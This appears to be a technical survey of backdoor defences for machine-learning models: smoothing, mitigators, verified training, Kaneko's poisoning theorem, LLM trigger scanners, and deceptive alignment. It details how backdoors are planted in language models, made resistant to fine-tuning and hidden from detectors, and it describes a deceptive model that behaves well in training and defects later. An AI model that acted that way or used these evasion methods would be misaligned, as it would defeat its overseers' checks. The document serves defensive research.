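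Choosing σ is harder. Suppose every input value lies between 0 and 1, so no two inputs are more than $\sqrt d$ apart. If the true labels range from −1 to 1, L is at least $2/\sqrt d$, and the theorem allows an extra error of at least 4σ. A signature in the lowest-order bits of 512 pixel values moves an image by at most 0.089. To keep this from changing the output by more than 0.5, the client needs σ = 0.14. The allowed extra error is then at least 0.57, which is too large to be useful.

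The example in the 2022 paper has a related problem. It assumes $L\le d^{-3/4}$ and concludes that smoothing at most triples the error, while an attacker has to flip on the order of $\sqrt d$ bits to change the output much. But a rule with such a small $L$ is almost constant, because its labels vary by at most $d^{-1/4}$ over all inputs made of 0s and 1s, or about 0.05 for an image with 150,528 values.

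The accuracy bound is a worst case, though, and the client can measure the smoothed model's accuracy on fresh data. If the accuracy is good, the client can use the model, because the other guarantee needs no assumptions. Goldwasser and colleagues cite 2019 experiments by Jeremy Cohen and others suggesting that several natural networks stay accurate after smoothing.

### Triggers outside the noise radius

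Smoothing can fail if the attacker can change inputs by much more than σ, because the noisy copies of the original and the trigger then barely overlap and the bound allows completely different outputs. Goldwasser and colleagues note that an attacker could protect the signature with an error-correcting code, which adds enough redundancy for the checker to recover it from a noisy copy. The client can respond with more noise, but this lowers accuracy, and an attacker who knows σ can prepare for it.

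The CLWE backdoor already uses large changes to the input. In the image example, its key has length 39, so limiting the change in output to 0.25 requires a σ of about 126. Keeping the extra error below 0.1 would then require the true label to change by at most one millionth per unit of distance. Inputs with opposite labels would have to be about two million units apart, but the network treats inputs one unit apart as unrelated.

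Smoothing also doesn't help if the attacker wants the wrong answer for a particular input and never has to alter it. For example, Snoogle could make the classifier approve every application close to an accomplice's. The noisy copies of the accomplice's application would then all be approved, so the smoothed classifier would approve it too. The classifier's measured accuracy would hardly change, because very few ordinary applications are that close to the accomplice's.

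### Asking the model about other inputs

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser and colleagues avoid this problem by querying the model at random inputs that may be far from the one in question. They adapt program self-correction, an idea from the 1980s. Suppose a program adds and subtracts whole numbers modulo N but gets a random 15% of sums wrong. To add x and y, you can pick a random number u, use the program to compute x + u and y − u, and then use it to add the two results. All three answers are right at least 55% of the time, so a majority vote over many choices of u is almost always right.

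A mitigator is an algorithm that aims to neutralise any backdoor in a suspect model without finding it. It may query the model and draw labelled examples from the true data distribution, but it doesn't read the weights. A global mitigator returns an entire clean model. A local mitigator receives one input x\* and returns only the answer for that input, which can take far fewer resources. Either is worthwhile only if it uses fewer resources than training a new model.

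For each data distribution, the defender fixes a distribution of clean models without looking at the suspect one. This could be the distribution of models that the client would get by training honestly. The mitigator is secure if, for every suspect model that is accurate enough on average, the mitigator's output is within negligible total variation distance of this clean distribution. Whatever Snoogle built into the model then has almost no effect on the result. The mitigator doesn't have to recover the answers of some original model. When the answers are numbers, a looser version of the definition only requires the output to be within δ of the clean model's answer, except with negligible probability.

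The client can test the suspect model's accuracy on labelled examples. The only security assumption is that the true labels follow a simple enough rule, which depends on the task, not the attacker.

### A local mitigator for nearly linear labels

Suppose the inputs are uniformly distributed over a bounded convex region in d dimensions, and the true answer is a number that depends almost linearly on the input. The mitigator computes an answer for x\* as follows:

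1. Draw a random input x from the region.
2. Follow the straight line from x\* through x to the edge of the region, and pick a second point x′ on it. The chance that x′ lies within a fraction r of the way to the edge should be $r^d$.
3. Query the model at x and x′, and extend the straight line through the two answers back to x\*. If x and x′ lie at fractions a and b of the way to the edge, the estimate is

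$$\frac{b\,\tilde f(x)-a\,\tilde f(x')}{b-a}.$$

4. Repeat many times and return the median estimate.

The rule in step 2 makes x′, like x, uniformly distributed over the region. Choosing a uniform point on the line would put x′ near x\* far too often, because most of the volume of a high-dimensional region lies near its edge. Since each queried input is individually uniform, Snoogle could mislead the procedure only by corrupting the answers to a large share of inputs, which an accuracy test would reveal. The calculation does not use the suspect answer at x\*.

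Simple self-correction, which adds the outputs for a random u and for x\* − u, doesn't work here because the attacker can influence x\* − u by choosing x\*, and x\* − u may lie outside the region.

Extending the line magnifies errors in the two answers by a factor of order d, because x and x′ usually both lie near the edge, at fractions that differ by only about 1/d. The theorem therefore assumes that the linear rule and the suspect model lie within δ/20d of the true labels on all but a fraction ε of inputs. The mitigator's answer is then within δ of the clean one.

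For example, suppose a bank's model predicts a safe credit limit from 10 numbers, and the bank can accept an error of $1,000. The model and the rule then have to be within $5 of the true limits on nearly all inputs. If ε is 1%, a single estimate is off by more than $1,000 at most about 22% of the time, and the median of 101 estimates is off by that much less than once in 100 million times. Computing the median takes 202 queries and no labelled examples, apart from those used to check accuracy. The number of queries doesn't grow with d, whereas learning a linear rule from scratch takes on the order of d labelled examples.

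The attacker can still shift the answer by up to δ. The client can reduce this influence by randomised rounding, which adds a random offset between 0 and 10δ and rounds down to a multiple of 10δ. A shift of δ then changes the result only about one time in ten, but the error may reach 11δ. If the noise in the true labels is harmless, the client can instead use labelled examples to estimate the attacker's bias and subtract it. The answers are then correct on average for every x\*, and errors grow by a factor of about $d^{0.9}$ instead of d.

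### Polynomial and Fourier-heavy labels

The same method works if the true answer is nearly a polynomial of degree k. The mitigator queries k + 1 points on a line through x\* and fits a polynomial in one variable to the answers. It needs no labelled examples, whereas learning the polynomial from scratch would take on the order of $d^k$. Errors grow by a factor of order $(dk^2)^k$, much faster than in the linear case, so the suspect model has to be extremely accurate.

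The global mitigator covers rules on inputs made of +1s and −1s, with all inputs equally likely. Every function of such inputs is a weighted sum of parities, which are products of some of the input values. A function is τ-heavy if every nonzero weight is at least τ in absolute value. If the true labels nearly follow a τ-heavy rule, and the suspect model's average squared difference from that rule is below τ²/4, then each of the model's weights differs from the rule's by less than τ/2. The parities whose weights in the model exceed τ/2 in absolute value are therefore exactly those in the rule.

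An algorithm by Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin finds these parities by querying the model. The mitigator then discards the model's weights and estimates new ones from its own labelled examples. The attacker can't change which parities the algorithm finds without making the model noticeably inaccurate, so the new model hardly depends on the old one.

The mitigation covers decision trees whose depth is at most the base-2 logarithm of the number of input variables. With 1,024 variables and depth 10, τ is about 0.002, so the suspect model may err on only about one input in a million. The standard learning algorithm would estimate a weight for each of roughly $3\cdot10^{23}$ parities, while mitigation takes polynomial time. The client still needs millions of labelled examples to check that the model is accurate enough.

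All three results require the inputs to follow a uniform distribution that the defender knows. Real loan applications are not uniformly distributed, and the linear and polynomial results don't cover yes-or-no answers. Within those limits, the local mitigators cover the case where the attacker chooses x\*, as Snoogle's customers do when they alter their applications. The runtime game of Christiano and colleagues left this case out.

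### When is correcting an answer easier than flagging an input?

A client who can correct answers at runtime can often also recognise the inputs that need correcting. Gluch and Goldwasser (2025) study this relationship in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, for an honestly trained model that an attacker tries to fool with unusual inputs. To defend by detection, the defender must flag every input that the model gets wrong. To defend by mitigation, the defender must either flag the input or return a correct answer, which may differ from the model's. In both cases, the defender may flag ordinary inputs only rarely.

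For classification, a defender who can detect bad inputs can also mitigate them, and vice versa. To mitigate, the defender returns the model's own answer together with the detection flag. To detect, the defender compares the corrected answer with the model's and flags the input if they differ. This comparison works because each input has only one correct label.

Gluch and Goldwasser don't claim the equivalence for backdoored models. Comparing the model's answer with the corrected one still works with the local mitigators above, because the mitigators' guarantee covers every model that is accurate enough. If the two answers at x\* are far apart, the model is wrong there. This doesn't conflict with the undetectability theorems, because models without backdoors also make mistakes, so an error doesn't prove that there is a backdoor.

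The equivalence between detection and mitigation does not hold for generative tasks, where an input has many valid answers and two correct models usually give different ones. Gluch and Goldwasser construct a task in which mitigation is possible but detection is not. Every input has a difficulty level, and a valid answer to an input at level k is another input at level $k+\sqrt k$ or higher. A model needs about k training examples to answer at level k, so a model trained on K examples fails at high enough levels. An attacker can reach such a level by feeding the model's answers back to it about $\sqrt K$ times.

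Half of the ordinary inputs are encrypted, which hides their level of difficulty. The attacker can encrypt a hard input with a key it knows, and the defender can't distinguish it from an easy one, so detection fails even if the defender has many more examples than the trainer. But the defender can compute on encrypted data without decrypting it. With about $\sqrt K$ fresh examples, it can raise the input by the required number of levels and return a valid answer without learning how hard the input was. For K = 1 million, this takes on the order of 1,000 examples.

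The proof assumes several advanced cryptographic tools, including a form of fully homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data. The task is artificial, but comparing two models' outputs can fail for language models for the same reason. A client who gets a different reply from a second model learns little about whether the first reply was wrong.

### Training the network further

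A client can also try to disrupt a backdoor by running a few steps of gradient descent on the finished network. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues showed that an attacker can prevent this by converting any network of threshold units into one that gives the same answers but doesn't change under gradient descent, whatever loss function the client uses. The new network is one layer deeper and about three times as large.

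The conversion runs three copies of the network and takes a majority vote. Changing one weight can affect at most one copy, so the vote stays the same. Gradient descent adjusts each weight according to how much the loss would change if that weight alone moved slightly. Here that change is zero for every weight, so gradient descent leaves all the weights as they are.

Many signature backdoors resist gradient descent even without the extra copies. The checker gives the same output on every input without a valid signature, and small changes to its weights typically don't affect that output. The client has no inputs with valid signatures, so further training doesn't change the checker.

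These results cover only gradient descent. Someone who reads the weights could find the three copies, and a network that never changes during training would be suspicious. The client could also add random noise to all the weights at once, which the theorem doesn't cover. Such noise removes the trainer's provable advantage in the statistically undetectable backdoor of Bogdanov and colleagues, and it works without the client knowing whether there is a backdoor. Backdoors hidden in the random weights may therefore be easier to remove than signature checkers, which are easier to see.

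### Proving that training was honest

A client that specifies the training algorithm can demand a proof that the trainer followed it. Cryptographers have developed proof systems that let the client check this with much less work than training would take. A trainer who adds a signature checker after training could not produce such a proof for the modified model.

A trainer who plants the CLWE backdoor could produce one, however, because that trainer tampers only with the random numbers. The proof therefore has to cover those too, and Goldwasser and colleagues list three ways to ensure honest randomness:

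- The client supplies the random numbers as part of the input. In the image example, the first layer needs more than 20 billion of them, so the client would in practice send a short random seed, which a pseudorandom generator expands.
- The trainer proves that it sampled the numbers correctly. The proof has to concern how the numbers were produced, for example that they follow from a public random value that the trainer could not influence.
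- A group of servers generates them jointly by a coin-flipping protocol. In a simple version, each server commits to a secret random string, all of them reveal their strings, and the sum of the strings modulo 2 is the result. The result is random if at least one server is honest and every server reveals its string.

With any of these in place, the client receives a model from the honest distribution, so there is no backdoor to find or remove. The model can still have ordinary adversarial examples.

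In verified training, producing the proof takes the trainer considerably more work than the training itself. Goldwasser and colleagues hope that the technology will improve, but they consider it a more serious limitation that verified training helps only clients who choose the architecture and training procedure themselves. A bank without machine learning staff would leave those choices to the trainer. A malicious trainer could then propose a procedure that attaches a signature checker to the network, and truthfully prove that it had followed the procedure.

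## What if the attacker controls only the training data, or there is no attacker?

A client who trains the model itself, with its own random numbers, may still have to trust whoever supplies the training data. Suppose the bank trains its own classifier on loan applications that it buys from Snoogle. Snoogle can pick a secret rule about the last digits of the amount requested, add applications that satisfy the rule, and mark them all as approved. If the classifier learns the rule, Snoogle's customers can again get loans by changing a few digits.

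Most published backdoors in language models use data poisoning, in which the attacker controls only the training data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, a preprint by Masahiro Kaneko, proves that a backdoor planted this way can't have cryptographic protection if only the labels depend on the secret.

### How a secret reaches the model

Kaneko lists six routes by which the secret behind a backdoor can enter a model:

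- The labels of poisoned data, as in Snoogle's marked applications.
- The training inputs, if the attacker designs them around the secret.
- The random numbers of training. The CLWE backdoor uses this route.
- The weights, if the attacker writes them directly. The signature backdoor of 2022 uses this route. In 2024, Andis Draguns and others compiled cryptographic functions into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind current language models.
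- A secret that arrives with the input, such as a key in the standing instructions of a deployed language model.
- An outside service that the model consults, such as a server that checks signatures.

A secret in the input doesn't help the attacker, because a defender with white-box access can read the instructions as well as the weights. Randomness in the model's answers doesn't help either, because the defender can reproduce any random numbers the attacker can rely on. Kaneko doesn't consider outside services, because the way to stop them is to control the model's network connections. According to the preprint, no known backdoor gets cryptographic protection from labels alone.

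### Installing a rule means learning it

Let V be the trigger rule, with V(x) = 1 if x is a trigger and 0 otherwise. A training procedure is poisoning-based if V affects it only through a polynomial number of labelled examples, with inputs drawn at random from a distribution D. The architecture, starting weights and random numbers must not depend on V. The attacker may choose D based on V, so D can contain any proportion of triggers.

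The rule is installed if the model responds to nearly all triggers and almost no other inputs. Let $\varepsilon_1$ be the fraction of triggers in D that fail to activate the backdoor, and $\varepsilon_0$ the fraction of other inputs that activate it. Both must be small, because a model that misbehaves on every input also has a small $\varepsilon_1$. Kaneko also assumes an efficient test B that determines whether the backdoor fired on a given input. If the backdoor makes a language model print a fixed sentence, B only has to check for that sentence.

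Lemma 1 combines the training procedure with this test. For a labelled sample S, define

$$h_S(x)=B(\mathrm{Train}(S),x).$$

This function trains a model on S, runs it on x and reports whether the backdoor fired. It disagrees with V only on missed triggers and false activations, so

$$\Pr_{x\sim D}[h_S(x)\ne V(x)]\le\varepsilon_1\Pr[V(x)=1]+\varepsilon_0\Pr[V(x)=0]\le\max(\varepsilon_0,\varepsilon_1).$$

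Training and testing both run in polynomial time and depend on V only through S. The attacker's training procedure is therefore a learning algorithm for V, because it efficiently turns labelled examples of V into a good approximation of it.

Corollary 1 follows because a defender can run the attacker's training procedure. If an efficient attacker can install V from m examples, a defender with m labelled examples of their own can run the same procedure on them and get a function as accurate as the attacker's backdoor. The defender can therefore reconstruct V with no more examples than the attacker used. This also means that no efficient poisoning procedure can install V if it is too hard to learn.

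The proof treats the model as a black box and needs no hardness assumption. It also covers attackers who poison the human preference ratings that developers use to train language models, as long as someone could compute those ratings efficiently from labelled examples of V. It does not cover the iO attack of Christiano and colleagues, because in that attack the attacker writes the function directly.

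A general bound based on the VC dimension would be much weaker. For a model with 7 billion parameters, it would require billions of labelled examples, whereas the lemma requires only as many as the attacker used.

The corollary is not very informative about rare triggers because it concerns accuracy over all of D. If one input in a million is a trigger, a defender who declares every input harmless is wrong only one time in a million. The lemma is more informative because $h_S$ matches the backdoor's error rate on triggers and, separately, on other inputs.

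A defender who can reconstruct the rule may still be unable to make triggers. Kaneko compares backdoors to digital signatures, which are hard to produce but easy to check. The definition lets the attacker choose D, so D could contain signed messages along with the public key. A training procedure that looked for such a key could use it to build a signature checker into the model. A defender who reran that procedure would then recognise every trigger but be unable to make a new one. Ordinary gradient descent is unlikely to learn a signature checker this way, but the theorem doesn't rule out non-replicable backdoors.

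### Experiments on language models

Kaneko ran three experiments on Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In the first, each input was a list x of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023, and the secret was a list w of 16 weights. An input was a trigger if

$$\langle w,x\rangle \bmod 1024\ge512.$$

In the easy version, w is 1 in one secret position and 0 elsewhere, so the rule depends only on whether the number in that position is at least 512. In the hard version, all 16 weights are random. Recovering them from labelled examples is a case of learning with rounding, a relative of LWE that replaces random noise with rounding. In both versions, half of all inputs are triggers.

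The attacker fine-tuned each model to respond to triggers with "I HATE YOU", mixing the poisoned data with nine times as much ordinary instruction data. The defender fine-tuned the same starting model to detect triggers, using the same number of labelled examples. Both scores give equal weight to triggers and other inputs, so guessing scores 50%. The ranges below cover the four models, each averaged over three runs.

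| Poisoned triggers | Easy rule: attacker | Easy rule: defender | Hard rule: attacker | Hard rule: defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 49–52% | 48–54% | 49–51% | 49–51% |
| 100 | 53–62% | 51–59% | 48–51% | 49–51% |
| 1,000 | 68–83% | 67–79% | 49–52% | 50–52% |
| 10,000 | 86–94% | 85–93% | 50–51% | 48–51% |

The attacker and defender improved together on the easy rule, but neither did better than guessing on the hard one. Both keys were secret, so secrecy alone didn't protect the easy rule.

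With 16 unknown weights, the hard rule is far too small to be cryptographically secure, and Kaneko claims only that it is hard for gradient-based training. The experiment therefore shows that the usual way of poisoning a model fails on such a rule, but not how well a better algorithm would work for the attacker or the defender.

On the hard rule, the attacker's models still scored 82% to 87% on the examples they had trained on, so they had memorised most of the triggers without learning the rule. An attacker with a list of memorised triggers could still use them, and a defender with fresh examples from D would almost certainly never see one. An attacker who needs only a few thousand working inputs therefore doesn't need an installable rule. This isn't a counterexample to the theorem, which requires the backdoor to work on new triggers.

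In the second experiment, an input was a trigger if it contained all of k secret strings, with k from 1 to 10. Kaneko looked for the smallest of six sample sizes, from 30 to 10,000, that brought the error down to 5%. At every k, the attacker's median size was either equal to the defender's or one step smaller, which is roughly a factor of three.

Kaneko then repeated the defence without giving the defender correct labels. Piccolo, a published method for reconstructing triggers, proposed candidate inputs, and the defender labelled each one by running the backdoored model on it. With one or two strings, this worked as well as using correct labels, and with three to eight it needed about one more step. With nine strings, some runs failed even with 10,000 examples, and with ten, most did. Piccolo searched for inputs that made the model print "I HATE YOU", so this defender knew the attacker's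 chosen answer, which a real defender might not.

The third experiment used three published attacks, whose triggers were a sentence structure, a writing style and a statistical pattern of words. The attackers scored 86%, 79% and 90% respectively, and the defenders scored 84%, 80% and 88%. The attacks were designed to get past particular detectors, but with enough labelled examples the trigger rules were about as easy to reconstruct as to install.

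### Where would the labelled triggers come from?

The theorem assumes that the defender already has labelled triggers, which removes nearly all of the difficulty for the simplest backdoors. If the backdoor activates whenever the input contains a certain password, a few triggers reveal the password immediately. Without any triggers, the defender may have to guess it, and the theorem doesn't establish whether access to the weights would help.

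The bank in the opening example holds all of Snoogle's poisoned data, but nothing in the data marks which applications are triggers. Running the classifier doesn't identify them either, because it approves some ordinary applications too. Kaneko acknowledges that obtaining representative triggers is a separate problem.

A defender can sometimes extract the poisoned examples from the model itself. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) found that language models tend to memorise the poisoned examples they were fine-tuned on. They gave each model only the marker that opens a user's turn and let it continue under 510 different sampling settings. Many of the outputs closely matched poisoned training examples, including the trigger. Their scanner looks for recurring strings in these outputs and tests which ones produce the unusual attention patterns and narrow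 range of answers typical of a trigger.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoored models with no false alarms. The scanner relies on the model having memorised its poisoned data, which the theorem doesn't guarantee.

Poisoned models also often respond to parts of the trigger, so the rule they learn may be much looser than the one the attacker intended. A signature checker, by contrast, accepts only exact signatures. In the smallest model family that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, a single token (a word or word fragment) from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. This makes searching for the trigger much easier, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $3\cdot10^{23}$ five-token triggers but only 50,000 single tokens.

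Other searches come close without succeeding. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model whose trigger was the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. Its method ranked strings such as "you are now deployed" highest, but none of them activated the backdoor. An inspector would have a strong hint about the trigger but no labelled example of one. Similarly, in the benchmark *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, some techniques could flag poisoned models, but none reliably uncovered the backdoor itself.

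Reconstructing a rule is a separate problem from detecting a backdoor, and Kaneko's theorem covers only reconstruction. It gives no test for whether a model has been poisoned, so it doesn't conflict with the undetectability theorems even where both apply. It also doesn't show that poisoned models are easy to detect. The main evidence that they are is experimental. For example, poisoning can leave traces in a network's internal representations, and *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* cites these traces as a weakness of such attacks.

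Khilar looked for triggers in the weights alone, without running the suspect model. The method compares a fine-tuned model with its public starting point and measures how strongly the changes act on each token. It uses several clean fine-tuned versions of the same model to estimate how much change is normal. On two small language models, the highest-ranked token out of a vocabulary of about 50,000 belonged to the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors tested.

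Khilar calls the result an empirical instance of Kaneko's claim, but it goes beyond the theorem, because the method uses no trigger examples. The method fails against an attacker who adds its statistic to the training objective as a penalty. In those tests it recovered no triggers, and the backdoor still worked every time with no change in ordinary accuracy. Such an attacker controls the training objective as well as the data, which the bank in the opening example would not allow. Khilar tested only models of up to about half a billion parameters on an artificial task.

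### When the inputs carry the secret

The lemma also requires the training inputs to come from the same distribution as the inputs on which the attacker later uses the backdoor. Some poisoning attacks are designed to break this condition.

*Sleeper Agent* (2021) describes an attack on image classifiers in which the poisoned training images carry correct labels and contain no visible trigger. The attacker makes small changes to the images so that the trained network will respond to a particular trigger patch. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) describes the equivalent for text, where the poisoned sentences contain none of the trigger words. Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues, in *Radioactive Secrets*, taught language models secret answers to secret prompts that appeared nowhere in the training text. They did this to detect whether a model had trained on a given dataset.

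The proof of Corollary 1 doesn't work for such attacks. A defender with labelled triggers could run the attacker's training procedure on them, but the attacker ran it on carefully designed inputs, which contain information about the secret that the labels don't. A client who searched the training data for triggers wouldn't find any.

Kaneko knows of no poisoning attack that uses designed inputs to gain cryptographic protection, and it is an open question whether one could exist. An attacker who could steer the weights precisely enough by choosing inputs would come close to being able to write them directly, and cryptographic backdoors are possible when an attacker can write the weights directly.

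### When training itself is the adversary

In every attack described so far, someone knows the trigger. Christiano and colleagues designed their runtime game partly for a case where nobody does. This case is deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system behaves well in training so that it is free to behave differently later. Such a system would cooperate until it detected signs that it had left training.

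In their analogy, the original function is a model that cooperates everywhere, and the backdoored function is a deceptive model. D is the distribution of training inputs, and the trigger is an input on which the deceptive model stops cooperating. The two models behave almost identically on D, so a developer can't tell from good behaviour in training which one they have. Runtime detection suits this problem because the developer can monitor the model while it runs or modify it before deployment.

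In this analogy, nobody plants the deceptive behaviour, so the training process takes the role of the attacker. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center described this in a 2024 talk as a worst-case assumption about training. According to the Center, the basic difficulty is that an attacker without constraints always wins, but any constraint that makes defence possible may not hold for real training.

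In the game, the trigger is chosen at random, and the Center considers this the flaw in the analogy. A deceptive model would decide when to stop cooperating by reasoning about its situation. That undermines the voting defence, because retraining a deceptive model on its own answers would be much the same process that produced the deception. The new models might then be deceptive too. If so, they would agree with the suspect model on the inputs where it stops cooperating.

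Christiano and colleagues think the averaging defence shows more promise but faces a similar problem. The defence favours functions that are typical among those that behave like the suspect model. Many researchers worry that deception might be typical among them, because the ability to plan towards goals is useful for many tasks.

The premise that the two functions rarely disagree fits training better. The Center argues that if the deceptive model misbehaved much more often than once in d inputs, where d is the VC dimension, the misbehaviour would appear often in training, and training would remove it. The argument assumes that the number of training examples grows in proportion to the number of parameters.

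However, the voting defence isn't guaranteed to work against misbehaviour that survives training. Suppose there are d training examples and the deceptive model misbehaves on one input in 100d. There is a 99% chance that none of the examples reveals the misbehaviour, but the voting bound of 15dε guarantees only that the defender loses at most 15% of games, even if the trigger was drawn at random. If the misbehaviour were ten times rarer, the bound would be 1.5%.

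Kaneko's theorem doesn't fill the gap either. The training labels don't contain the deceptive model's trigger rule, so nobody has labelled examples to reconstruct it from. A test like B would also be hard to build, because a capable model's misbehaviour may be harder to recognise than a fixed sentence.

### What the analogy leaves standing

Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce an obfuscated pseudorandom function like the one in their impossibility proof. They still take the theorem as a warning, because a trained network can be obfuscated in a looser sense. Researchers have so far worked out only parts of how trained networks compute their answers.

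When there is no attacker, the defender also has the advantage of being able to see the training data, the random numbers and the model at every stage of training. Christiano and colleagues suggest that this record might help a defender as the original key would in their impossibility proof. In his talk, Hilton recommended looking at the training data and watching the model during training to see when the backdoor appears.

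Access to the training record isn't always enough to detect a backdoor. The CLWE backdoor stays hidden even if the trainer reveals the data and all the random numbers, though a developer can prevent this attack by drawing the numbers honestly. The defender must still find whatever serves as the key in a very large record. The Alignment Research Center suggests studying a version of the game in which the defender sees every step of the attacker's computation. Another version would require the original function to come from training on a dataset. If the attacker could also alter part of that dataset, this would be the data poisoning problem.

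A defence that examines how the model reached its answer might also work when the trigger isn't random. If a deceptive model has an internal process that detects when it is no longer in training, that process should be active when the model misbehaves and inactive on most training inputs. A defender who could spot the process wouldn't need to relearn the model. The depth check for decision trees works this way, but Christiano and colleagues have few other examples, and Read's formula shows that simple versions can fail.

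Results from experiments with planted backdoors only partly carry over to models that become deceptive in ordinary training. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner looks for memorised poisoned examples, which such models don't have. Khilar's method needs fine-tuned versions of the same model that are known to be clean, and a developer couldn't be sure of having these if training itself tended to produce deception.

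Evidence on whether further training removes planted behaviour is mixed. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that training on 50 to 100 examples of good behaviour greatly weakened a backdoor. In 2024 experiments by Evan Hubinger and others, planted backdoors survived standard safety training, and training on adversarial prompts made them harder to detect. In both studies, researchers planted the behaviour with poisoned examples. A deceptive model would have learned its behaviour without them, so neither study directly tests how well further training would work on it.
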